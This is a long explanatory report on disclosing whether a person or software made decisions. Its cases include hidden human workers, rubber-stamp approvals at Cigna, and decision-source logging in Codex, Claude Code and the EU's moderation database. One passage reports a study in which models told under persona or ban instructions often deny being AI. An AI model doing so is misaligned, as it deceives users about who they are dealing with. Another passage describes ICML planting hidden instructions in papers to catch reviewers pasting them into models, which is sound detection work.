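The two methods have different risks of bias. A model that receives one answer at a time can't carry an impression from one question to the next, and the conversion removes some of the spelling and grammar that might hint at a candidate's background. A human assessor can pick up such hints across the interview and may let one bad answer affect how they judge the rest. The vendor's reassuring test results apply only to the models, so a recruiter would be wrong to rely on them for candidates assessed by a person.

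Brännström and colleagues inferred these risks from the information available to each scorer and did not measure whether the human assessors were actually more biased. Reading the whole interview can also help a candidate, for instance one who writes "as I said above" in an answer that makes little sense alone. In either case, two equal totals may mean different things, and the recruiter comparing them cannot tell. The same failure was described earlier for refunds, where approvers see different evidence and the recipient sees only the result.

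Candidates were misinformed more directly. They were told that AI would interview and evaluate them, which was false for anyone whose interview went to a person. Even the other candidates were not told that the friendly chat had no part in the scoring, and the former candidates whom the researchers interviewed had not realised this. A candidate might put effort into making a good impression in the chat, or might write more carefully on learning that a stranger would read every word. The study shows that such misunderstandings occur, but it included too few former candidates to show how common they are.

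A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), asks which questions each person in the process could answer. In one example, a rejected candidate appeals. The candidate's answers to questions 3 and 4 were hostile and scored zero. Answers 5 to 20 were very good but all scored low. The official who hears the appeal can see that something is wrong but cannot tell what, because the file doesn't show whether a person or a model scored the answers. If a person did, the hostile answers may have biased that person against the rest, and a second assessor could score the later answers without seeing the earlier ones. If a model did, that explanation is impossible, and someone should test the scoring module.

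The municipality's head of personnel would also have had difficulties under the two deeper ways of adopting the tool. According to the researchers' analysis, that manager could not have traced where candidates' personal data went, and could only partly have answered whether the process was designed to treat everyone the same way. The undisclosed human scoring was the only obstacle to a better answer in both cases.

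The vendor's system already held the information needed to remove it. After the assessment, the vendor had to disclose which candidates people had scored, a change much like adding the `decided_by` field to the shop's approval record. Staff found the defect before the municipality adopted the tool, so the case does not show a hiring decision that went wrong. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that the municipality paid for the assessment, and confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking the documents behind it.

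### Nate, Presto, Just Walk Out and Builder.ai

Field researchers depend on what companies choose to show them, but prosecutors and regulators can demand internal records. Two American cases are based on such records, and both concern what companies told investors.

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any online shop with a single tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the indictment, he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases and that people stepped in only for unusual cases. The prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors, many of them at a call centre in the Philippines, entered the orders by hand, and that the share of automated purchases was effectively zero. They also allege that the company tracked this share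 on a dashboard and that Saniger restricted access to it. If these allegations are true, Nate had an accurate internal record of how much of the work was automated, and investors made their decisions without it.

Presto Automation sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the company had misled investors. Presto had claimed that its system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human intervention. It also found that Presto had earlier failed to disclose that another company owned and ran the speech recognition in its product. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine.

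The number of people behind a service matters greatly to investors, because a company that needs a worker for every order can't grow as cheaply as one that needs only software. It is less clear how much it matters to customers, since a contractor may have bought the right shoes and a remote worker may have entered the right burger order. But Nate's customers had reason to care who handled their names, addresses and purchases.

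Amazon's Just Walk Out is a disputed case. Cameras and sensors track what shoppers take from a store, and Amazon charges them when they leave. *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025), a study of self-checkout, summarises both sides. The news site *The Information* reported in 2024 that about 1,000 people in India had reviewed roughly 70% of transactions in 2022. Amazon denied that the system relied on "human reviewers watching from afar" and said that the workers labelled data to improve it. In April 2024, it also publicly acknowledged that staff checked a small minority of shopping visits when the software could not determine with confidence what a customer had taken.

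Much of the disagreement is about which job the reviewers were doing. Someone who labels last week's video helps to train the next version, while someone who corrects a shopper's bill before Amazon charges it helps to make the decision. The figures are also hard to compare, because Amazon didn't say how small the minority was and the share could have fallen between 2022 and 2024. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that "Just Walk Out was really a thousand people watching cameras", or the claim that people played no part in the bills.

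Builder.ai, a London company that offered to build apps with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha, became insolvent in May 2025. Former engineers told the technology writer Gergely Orosz that the company had built real tools on top of language models. They said it also employed many human developers to build customers' apps, which was part of the service it sold. They denied a claim, widely shared after the insolvency, that Natasha had been 700 engineers in India pretending to be a chatbot.

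In 2019, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that people did most of the work that Builder.ai, then called Engineer.ai, attributed to AI. But the immediate cause of the company's collapse was financial. It had greatly overstated its revenue, and a lender seized most of its cash. The case is therefore reasonable evidence of inflated claims about automation, but poor evidence of people impersonating a chatbot.

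### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI has hundreds of hidden contractors who read people's conversations with ChatGPT. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked instructions, internal messages and real user prompts. For each conversation, a contractor summarises what the user wanted, then rates and criticises several replies written by the model. The aims include making ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to present itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

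ChatGPT wrote the replies that users received, and these contractors' ratings influence only later versions of the model. A "written by a model" label would be accurate for every reply, but users would still have a false idea of who might read what they type.

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through software that removes personal details, but acknowledged that some get through. Reviewers may also see a summary of what the user has asked about before, which can include where the person lives. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself, which suggests that they didn't expect a human reader. One person who works with the prompts thought that users had no idea people were reading them. That is an informed guess, since nobody in the article surveyed users.

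Someone who describes their marriage breaking down to an automated service may be willing to have a model process the details but not to have a contractor read them. They need to know whether a person will read the message before they type it, so a disclosure attached to the reply would come too late.

### How common concealment is, and whether disclosure would have helped

These cases don't show how many automated services depend on hidden people. An often-cited figure comes from the investment firm MMC Ventures, which reviewed more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe in 2019. Tubaro and colleagues recount that the firm found evidence of AI matching the company's claims in about 60% of them, while newspapers reported that the other 40% did not use AI. Even if the newspapers were right, it wouldn't mean that people were secretly doing the work, because those companies could have been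 running on ordinary software.

The known cases came to light because someone leaked documents, investors lost money or a public body ordered an assessment, so they aren't a representative sample. They leave out firms that successfully hide their workers and firms that openly combine people and software without causing a scandal. Studies that recruit workers through platforms provide much more information about the people doing the tasks than about what each client tells its customers. A fair estimate of how often services hide their workers would require a random sample of services, with access to their work records and the notices their customers saw.

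The harm that disclosure would have prevented is just as hard to determine, and it probably differs from case to case. If the charges are true, Nate's investors would have had good reason not to invest had they seen the dashboard. Sam would have known to ask for a second look at his photographs. Ayesha's pay would probably have stayed the same if Uber had told passengers about her. A ChatGPT user who learned about the contractors might withhold private details, or might carry on as before because the service is useful.

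The recruitment tool's vendor knows which candidates people scored, so it could test the effect of disclosure by showing this to some recruiters, withholding it from others and comparing the shortlists. Three months after the assessment, staff at the municipality told Brännström and colleagues about new checkpoints and better records in their hiring process, but the researchers did not examine whether anyone had made a different hiring decision.

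## Case studies of human approval in name only

A customer can also be misled into believing that a person made a decision when a model did, or when a person signed it without looking. This happens even in work that companies pay for because they want human judgement.

### People who pass on a model's work

Contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies are hired to supply human judgement. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several had lost their work on OpenAI projects for using AI to do it. Contractors who check others' work look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspicious speed. Internal rules bar these checkers from using AI detectors, because the detectors are considered unreliable, and from using the writing assistant Grammarly. Checkers also may not tell suspects what gave them away, since the suspects could then hide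 it next time.

Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. There is no reliable count of them, but one contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands.

A human rating is valuable to OpenAI because it is independent of the model. A contractor who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better submits the chatbot's preference as their own, and OpenAI may then train on it as if it were a person's. But keeping AI out doesn't guarantee judgement either. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about giving ratings that were human but worse than useless, by choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst.

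Crowd workers began using chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Mechanical Turk a dollar per summary to summarise abstracts from a medical journal, a tedious task that a chatbot can do easily (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). To detect machine-written summaries, they trained a classifier on 128 summaries that workers had written for a study published in 2019 and 320 generated with ChatGPT. The classifier correctly labelled 99% of test examples it had not seen.

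The classifier flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries at its ordinary threshold and 15 at a much stricter one, so Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that workers had used a model for 33% to 46% of them. As a partial check, they used keystroke logs to identify five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, and the classifier marked all five as human. But with only 46 summaries, the true share could plausibly have been from 20% to 61%.

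The newest measurement is in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which uses data from July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform popular with academics. They suspected a respondent of using a model if the respondent copied a passage of the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. By that test, 8% of respondents on Prolific had used a model, compared with 84% on Mechanical Turk.

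The difference between 46% and 84% doesn't establish a rise, because the studies used different tasks and tests. Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions, and some respondents on Mechanical Turk may have ticked "yes" to using AI without reading the question. Still, Mechanical Turk, which Amazon sells as a human workforce, now returns a lot of text that its workers probably didn't write.

Xu and Malkin also tried blocking copy and paste for another group on Mechanical Turk. About 29% of that group gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Some respondents seem to have disabled the block. The restriction may have reduced the use of models, but it didn't make people think about the questions.

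### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

Scientific conferences depend on a similar promise. Organisers ask researchers to review submitted papers, and authors assume that those researchers have read them. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML had two rules for reviewers. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either rule.

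*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught 506 of these reviewers using a model anyway, in 795 reviews. They had hidden text in each paper's PDF, invisible to a person but readable by a model, with an instruction to include two particular phrases in the review. They chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to write both by chance. They estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at one in 10,000, and a person checked every case. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of the reviewers.

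The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The share among reviewers who had accepted the ban must be higher, because the total also includes reviews under the permissive rule. The method misses anyone who removes the hidden text or rewrites the model's answer. It caught people who pasted in the PDF and copied the result, even though the trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

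Agarwal and colleagues did not judge the quality of the reviews, and a model's review can be useful when readers know that a model wrote it. The AI conference AAAI added official AI reviews in 2026. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, although the model had trouble judging which flaws mattered most.

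*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) is less favourable. It compares human and AI review scores for 8,015 papers at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. When an accepted paper is paired with a rejected one, the human scores rank the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, and the AI scores about 71%. But the people who made the final decisions could read the reviews, so these figures partly measure which reviews influenced them.

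ICLR allowed its 2026 reviewers to use models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. Outsiders have tried to work out how many did, with very different results. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on the reviews of about 600 papers:

| | Human | Refined with AI | Fully AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EditLens** | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| **Sem-Detect** | 34% | 61% | 5% |

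Nobody knows the true shares, but both detectors put many reviews in the middle category. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) calls its own division of reviews into human and AI too simple, because many reviewers probably form the scientific judgement themselves and have a model polish the wording. An author who received such a review would reasonably call it human. If a reviewer instead took the verdict from a model and rewrote it by hand, a detector might classify the review as human, but the author would have much more reason to complain.

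### Asking whether a person is there

If the text doesn't show whether someone used AI, one could ask them. Xu and Malkin asked 150 people on Prolific and assured them that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. None said they had used AI, although five had copied and pasted in ways that suggested they had.

Models aren't reliable about this either. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how often conversational models acknowledge being AI when someone asks. The researchers put 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", to six models in text. They varied the operator's instructions 35 ways and repeated each combination ten times, for 7,000 tests per model. They counted an evasive answer as a failure to disclose.

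Most of the models almost always disclosed that they were AI when their instructions were only to be a helpful assistant. With a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. It fell further with an instruction to stay in character. Under an explicit ban on admitting to being AI, every model disclosed in fewer than 1.5% of text tests. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the instructions helped only a little, since the rate under the ban remained below 25%.

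The persona result matters most for a business like the shop. An operator could name its support agent "Dana" to sound friendly, without meaning to deceive anyone, and the agent might then tell customers that it is a person. But the tests used single questions in English, and some of the models, including GPT-4o, are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current models. Since disclosure rates were high without a persona, developers could probably train models to disclose more consistently.

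Even an honest agent can answer only for itself, so a customer who asks "Are you a person?" may get a true answer and still be wrong about whether a person or a model approved the refund.

### Signatures without examination

In the cases so far, a model did work that carried a person's name. A person can also personally sign a decision while contributing almost nothing to it, as doctors at the US health insurer Cigna allegedly did.

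In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors signed claim denials in batches without opening the patients' files. The report drew on internal Cigna documents and interviews with former staff. Software compared each claim with a list, called PxDx, of the tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for each diagnosis. This fixed rule proposed a denial when they didn't match, and a doctor approved it. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

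According to the documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared such cases.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test. A Cigna doctor had signed the letter, which described the test as not medically necessary, although the test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

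Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It argued that its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a denial. It said they could work efficiently because the coverage policies already reflected the medical evidence. In its answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

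The patients had sued in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, ended their claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Under their health plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", Courthouse News reported.

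At that stage a court assumes that most of the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd has not found that the doctors failed to review the claims. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a new timetable under which they would argue until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

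The ruling depended partly on what Cigna had told patients about the process. A Cigna medical officer swore that the company sends a separate letter whenever it denies a claim through PxDx. Three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter on file and no other evidence, so Drozd ruled that they could not sue over the use of PxDx. A fourth, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter indicating that his claims had been reviewed through PxDx, but he alleges that he learned of the practice only from ProPublica's article. A patient evidently can't tell from the name of the process how little a doctor may have done.

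Human approval in name only predates AI. After the US housing crash, mortgage companies that wanted to repossess a home often had to give the court a sworn statement of the facts of the loan. Their staff signed these statements in bulk, a practice critics called robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute during working hours, without personally checking the facts. At a document-processing company called DocX, employees signed the name of a colleague, Linda Green. In 2012, five large mortgage companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

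A legal requirement for a named person's signature and far more cases than that person could read were enough to produce robo-signing. People who approve a coding agent's commands one after another are under similar pressure. The purpose of having a person sign is to catch exceptions, such as van Terheyden's blood test. Those checks are needed even if most of the borrowers had stopped paying, as the mortgage companies argued, and even if many PxDx denials followed Cigna's policy, as they may have.

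### Evidence that a review took place

A record that allows only "person" or "model" doesn't distinguish a real review from a nominal sign-off, and neither entry is accurate for a clerk who asked a chatbot what to do and copied its answer. The same problem arises in data protection law, which is why that law tests whether human involvement was meaningful. Four further facts would help a reader judge whether it was, although people can manipulate all of them.

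A very short review time can show that a real review didn't happen, since nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. But some honest reviews are quick, because an experienced clerk may need only a few seconds for an obvious case. A long review time proves much less, because a reviewer can open a claim and do something else, or a manager can disable the "approve" button for 30 seconds to make everyone's times look acceptable. Speed is also a poor sign that someone is using AI. Xu and Malkin found that the survey respondents they suspected of using AI took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference could be due to chance.

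**Material opened** is more specific. If the log shows that Dana never opened the photograph, she can't have examined the tear. But she could open every photograph and close it immediately, or have a script do so. The shop could also display the photograph automatically on the approval screen, so every log entry would record it as opened. Requiring a written reason used to make faking a review more work, but a model can now write a plausible reason for every claim.

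A company can give a clerk the power to refuse but discourage its use, for example by requiring one click to approve and a ten-minute form to refuse. Scorecards that reward speed have a similar effect. An auditor should therefore check what happened after earlier refusals, including whether a manager reversed them and whether the clerk suffered for them. Even if the company respected those refusals, it might have done so only because little money was at stake.

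**Rate of refusal** shows whether the power is ever used. For PxDx, where the software proposed denials, the equivalent is how often a doctor overruled it and paid the claim. ProPublica's figures count denials, so they don't reveal this. A low rate isn't suspicious in itself, because the proposals may be good. Suppose that a share *b* of the shop's proposed refunds are wrong, that wrong ones turn up independently, and that Dana catches them all without refusing any sound ones. Her chance of refusing none of *n* claims is then:

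```
P(no refusals) = (1 − b)^n
```

If 2% of the proposals are wrong, a reviewer who refuses only those has a 67% chance of refusing none of the first 20, so a record with no refusals is weak evidence that she isn't checking. After 300 proposals the chance is about 0.2%, and an auditor should ask how she reviews them.

This rate is easy to fake as well. If 20 of 1,000 proposed refunds are wrong, a clerk who refuses 20 at random will match the expected rate but will stop, on average, fewer than one of the wrong refunds. The shop could also improve the rate by sending Dana claims that any rule would have rejected.

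A better test is to plant claims that the shop knows are wrong and count how many the clerk stops. A clerk who refused claims at random would catch very few of these. But clerks may learn to recognise the planted claims and warn each other, so the shop has to keep changing them. It also has to keep the details secret, for the same reason OpenAI's checkers don't explain their suspicions.

The shop also has to decide who examines the results. Dana benefits if her reviews look careful, and her manager benefits if the refunds desk looks careful and fast. Cigna's managers used figures on how quickly its doctors worked to track output, and those figures became evidence of poor review only when reporters obtained them.

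## Deployed systems that record who decided

Some systems already record whether a person or software made a decision. Two coding agents do this in logs for the companies that use them, and EU law requires online platforms to do it in a public database of billions of decisions.

### Codex and its reviewer agent

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and which websites it can reach. It acts freely inside the sandbox but has to request approval for most things beyond it. A setting called `approvals_reviewer` determines who answers. Usually it is the user, but with the value `auto_review` it is a second Codex agent. OpenAI describes the steps:

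1. The main agent requests approval for one action outside the sandbox.
2. Codex sends the reviewer agent that exact request and a shortened transcript of the session.
3. The reviewer approves or refuses and gives its reasons.
4. After an approval, the action runs. After a refusal, Codex passes the reasons to the main agent and tells it to find a safer method or ask the user.

The transcript includes the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. A user answering the same request would also know things they had never typed, such as which folder holds the only copy of their thesis. The user and the reviewer therefore decide on different evidence, even though the rest of Codex treats their answers the same way.

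*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 went to the reviewer agent, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the main agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. If the user had been the reviewer, all 720 requests would have interrupted a person. Experiments are needed to measure how many bad actions such a reviewer catches. But if a log recorded the 713 approvals without labeling them as a model's decisions, a reader could think a person had made them.

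Even in this mode, a person makes some of the decisions. For example, the user still directly gives Codex permission to operate another application on the computer. Each decision therefore needs its own label, because a single label for the whole session would not show which decisions the person made.

A user can also select an action the reviewer recently refused and approve it for one more attempt. Codex sends the action back to the reviewer with a note that the user has approved it. The reviewer can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. If the action runs, the decision is mixed, because both a person and a model approved it.

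By default, Codex keeps transcripts of the reviews on the user's own computer. These can help the user understand why the reviewer refused something, but they are weak evidence for an outsider because the user can usually delete them. Companies can also have Codex send a log of events, including approval decisions, to a central system. The log entry for a tool decision originally had two possible sources, `config` for a decision that followed from the settings and `user` for a decision made by a person. In March 2026 an OpenAI engineer added a third, `automated_reviewer`, for approvals by the reviewer agent. The source field is now almost identical to the `decided_by` field proposed earlier for the shop, and adding the third value was a small change to the code.

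OpenAI's own security team uses these logs to investigate alerts (OpenAI, 2026). When monitoring software reports that Codex did something unusual on an employee's computer, an AI system reads the original request, the tool activity and the approval decisions. It then passes its analysis to the security team, who judge whether the event was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem. A model is therefore often the first to read the label, and it will use whatever the field contains, whereas a person who misreads "approved" might still wonder who approved the action.

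### Claude Code's six sources

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, can send a similar log to a company's own monitoring system. Whenever someone or something allows or refuses the use of a tool, it records a "tool decision" event with the tool's name, the answer and the source of the decision. The documentation from Anthropic lists six sources:

| Source | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `config` | An automatic decision, based on a rule, the current permission mode or an earlier approval |
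| `hook` | A decision by an extension that the company or user has added |
| `user_temporary` | The user allowed the action once, or for the rest of the session |
| `user_permanent` | The user allowed it and asked not to see the question again |
| `user_reject` | The user answered "No" |
| `user_abort` | The user closed the question without answering |

Claude Code also has an "auto" mode, in which a separate classifier model judges actions instead of the user. None of the six sources is specific to that classifier. But "auto" is a permission mode, and `config` covers decisions that follow from the current mode, so the log very probably records the classifier's approvals as `config`. That value also covers a rule that someone wrote months ago and a tool that Anthropic considers safe in every case. According to Anthropic's documentation, the event doesn't show which of these applied, so a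 reader can't tell whether a model judged the action or a rule allowed it.

Other logged events can help narrow down who or what approved an action. Claude Code logs changes of permission mode, so a reader might find that the user switched to "auto" ten minutes before the action. But a rule or an earlier approval could still have covered it. Adding a seventh source for the classifier would remove the doubt, as the third source did in Codex.

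The value `hook` is ambiguous in a different way. A hook can run a script, ask a model, or send a request to a web service, which might forward the question to a person. Claude Code logs the type of each hook at the start of a session, so a company with a single hook can work out what made the decision. A company with several may have to investigate further.

The most confusing entries come from decisions a person made earlier. Suppose a developer tells Claude Code in the terminal to run the project's tests without asking again. The log records `user_permanent` for that choice and `config` each time the saved rule applies afterwards. When another program runs the session, the log records `user_permanent` for the original choice and for every later match. If the tests run 200 times, the terminal log contains one human decision and the other log contains 200, although the developer decided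 only once in each case. The separate reuse records in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design would avoid this.

The meaning of the labels has also changed between versions. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded `user_reject` when a permission request failed, for instance because a program returned an invalid answer. It has since recorded `config` in these cases. An auditor who used the older logs to calculate how often developers refuse actions would have counted software faults as human refusals. Codex, by comparison, reports a reviewer's timeout to the main agent separately from a refusal.

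When a developer has signed in with a Claude account, each event includes their email address. The company needs the address to find out whose session caused a problem. But the address also appears beside `config` decisions, so a report listing "actions by user" could make it look as if the developer approved hundreds of commands they never saw. The log omits the text of each command unless the company turns it on, and Anthropic warns that the details may be sensitive.

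A separate tracing feature, still in beta, measures how long each tool waited for a permission decision. Combining this wait time with `user_temporary` entries could reveal someone who approves long commands in half a second.

Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the corresponding documentation for its Cowork agent, lists the same six sources. Both products send the events to the employer's monitoring system, so a customer whose data the agent handled would have to ask the employer for them.

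### Signed approval receipts

A company can alter its own logs, which is a problem if it later disagrees with a bank or a customer about who approved something. Approval receipts are meant to survive such a dispute. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, sets out one format in detail, using the example of an agent that proposes a $2.4 million bank transfer:

1. Software writes the transfer in a standard form, including the amount, the receiving account and the agent that proposed it, and computes a hash of the result.
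2. It puts that hash into a second record with the approver's identifier, the exact version of the policy, the system that will rely on the approval, a random number used only once, and an expiry time 15 minutes later.
3. The approver's device signs a hash of the second record. It uses a key that the company running the approval service doesn't have, so that company can't forge the signature.
4. In the strongest arrangement, the bank's payment system checks the signature before it pays. It also marks the approval as used, so that nobody can present it there again.
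5. The finished receipt combines the signature with proof that the approval went into a tamper-evident log. Others can check it later without contacting the approval service.

The agent that proposes an action can't also approve it, and a policy can require several approvers. The agent may attach its reason for asking for approval, chosen from six categories such as "irreversibility" or "uncertainty", with a comment of up to 280 characters. Because the signature covers the reason, the receipt proves that the reason was part of what the approver signed, but not that it was why the agent asked.

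Schrock defines an approver as a named human, but the signature proves only that someone or something used a key. A directory links the key to a name, so the receipt is only as reliable as whoever maintains that directory.

In the strictest class of approval, the device must verify its user before it signs, typically with a fingerprint or a PIN. This makes it much harder for a script to sign on its own, but the signature doesn't show how carefully the person read what they approved.

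Schrock's format allows a partial check of what the approver had a chance to read. The signed record may include a hash of the text that the device prepared for display, and a verifier can test whether this text matches the transfer. That would catch an approval screen that described a $2,400 payment as $240. The record doesn't prove that the text appeared on the screen or that the action was safe or legal, and Schrock states that it doesn't show that the approver understood the text.

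These receipts are proposals, not yet a standard. Schrock's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its file name begins with "draft-schrock" rather than "draft-ietf", which means it is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted. The heading "Standards Track" describes what Schrock hopes the draft will become. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, a company named after the format. The draft expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

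The August 2026 version also adds a missing field for the name of the system relying on the approval. The previous version's abstract listed that name as something the approver would sign, but its example record had no field for it. Another individual draft, OASNT, includes a hash of the exact text shown to the approver, and Schrock explains how to combine the two drafts. These competing formats may change considerably before anyone can depend on them.

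Payment systems also need to record whether a person was involved. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, a shopper who is present at the purchase signs the exact contents and price of the cart. A shopper who wants an agent to buy something later signs the conditions in advance, such as "this coat, if it costs less than $200". In the protocol's first version, the data for the card network and the bank indicates whether an agent took part and whether the shopper was present. A bank can use this to assess fraud risk or handle a dispute. As with a standing approval, a shopper marked "not present" still made a decision by choosing the conditions.

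### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced the largest trial of labels that record who made a decision. Under Article 17, a service that removes someone's post, suspends their account or restricts them in certain other ways must give that person a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automated means. Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. The label is therefore meant for both the person affected and the public, a much wider audience than a coding agent's log has.

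The European Commission's *API and Schema* specifies two required fields:

| Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| `automated_detection` | Yes; No |
| `automated_decision` | Fully automated; Partially automated; Not automated |

Having two fields lets a platform record the detection of a problem separately from the decision about it. If software flags a photograph and a moderator then decides to remove it, the platform can enter "Yes" for detection and "Not automated" for the decision. But the schema lists the three decision values without definitions, and an example error message further down the same page describes the field as accepting only "Yes" or "No". There is also no value for "unknown", so a platform that hasn't kept track of who decided must still choose one of the three.

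The European Commission's live site shows 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over 180 days. It lists 43% of the decisions, about 1.6 billion, as fully automated. The total changes daily, and a Commission search page with entries from 26 August 2026 showed 3.74 billion.

Most of the statements come from Google Shopping and concern product listings, according to *dsa statements of reasons*, a guide on a personal website. The overall figure of 43% therefore depends heavily on how one shopping service labels its decisions, and it is not typical of social media. Researchers usually examine platforms separately.

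*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), one of the first large studies, covered shops and app stores as well as social media. It concluded that a database built on self-reported data could provide only limited transparency. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) found that platforms enforced the vast majority of their decisions automatically and uniformly across European countries. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) compared the database's first 100 days of data with other documents from the same platforms. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) made a similar comparison in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, after the Commission had tried to standardise the reporting.

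| Study | Year | Statements | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushal and colleagues | 2024 | 131 million | All those the EU had designated as very large |
| Trujillo and colleagues | 2023 | 353 million | Eight social media platforms |
| *Trading nuance for scale?* | 2025 | 439 million | Eight very large platforms |
| Trujillo and colleagues | 2026 | 630 million | Eight social media platforms |

Platforms' entries in this field differed widely. In the second half of 2025, TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Pinterest labelled 99% as partially automated and reported that software had not detected the content in those cases. Facebook and Instagram labelled none as fully automated, and X labelled nearly all of its decisions as not automated. If these labels were accurate, a user who lost a post on TikTok would usually have good reason to ask for a first review by a person,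 while on X a person would nearly always have reviewed the post already.

### X's manual decisions

Trujillo and colleagues could also compare X's labels with its transparency report. The law also requires large platforms to publish these reports, with totals for the same kinds of moderation. X's report for 28 August to 20 October 2023 listed about 56,000 actions on content, 36.5% of them automated, and about 2 million actions on accounts, 74.3% of them automated. X explained in the report that machine-learning models flagged posts and that it sometimes acted on a model's output without human review.

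Trujillo and colleagues found 466,400 statements from X in the database's first 100 days, which partly overlapped with that period. In every statement, X had marked both the detection and the decision as not automated.

This alone doesn't prove that X mislabelled any particular decision. X submitted far fewer statements than it reported actions, so it could in theory have submitted them only for manual actions. Article 17 also exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which includes much ordinary spam. About 95% of the reported actions on accounts were for spam and platform manipulation, so many of the automated ones may not have needed a statement.

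Other fields make the labels hard to believe. According to the statements, X acted on every item the day it appeared, without using software to find the items or decide what to do about them. X also classified 99.8% of the items as synthetic media, a category that includes AI-generated images, although its transparency report was mainly about spam, violent speech and harassment. A likely explanation is that X's reporting software filled in the same default values for almost everything. If so, nobody at X would have considered whether "not automated" was true, but readers of the database would still assume that someone had.

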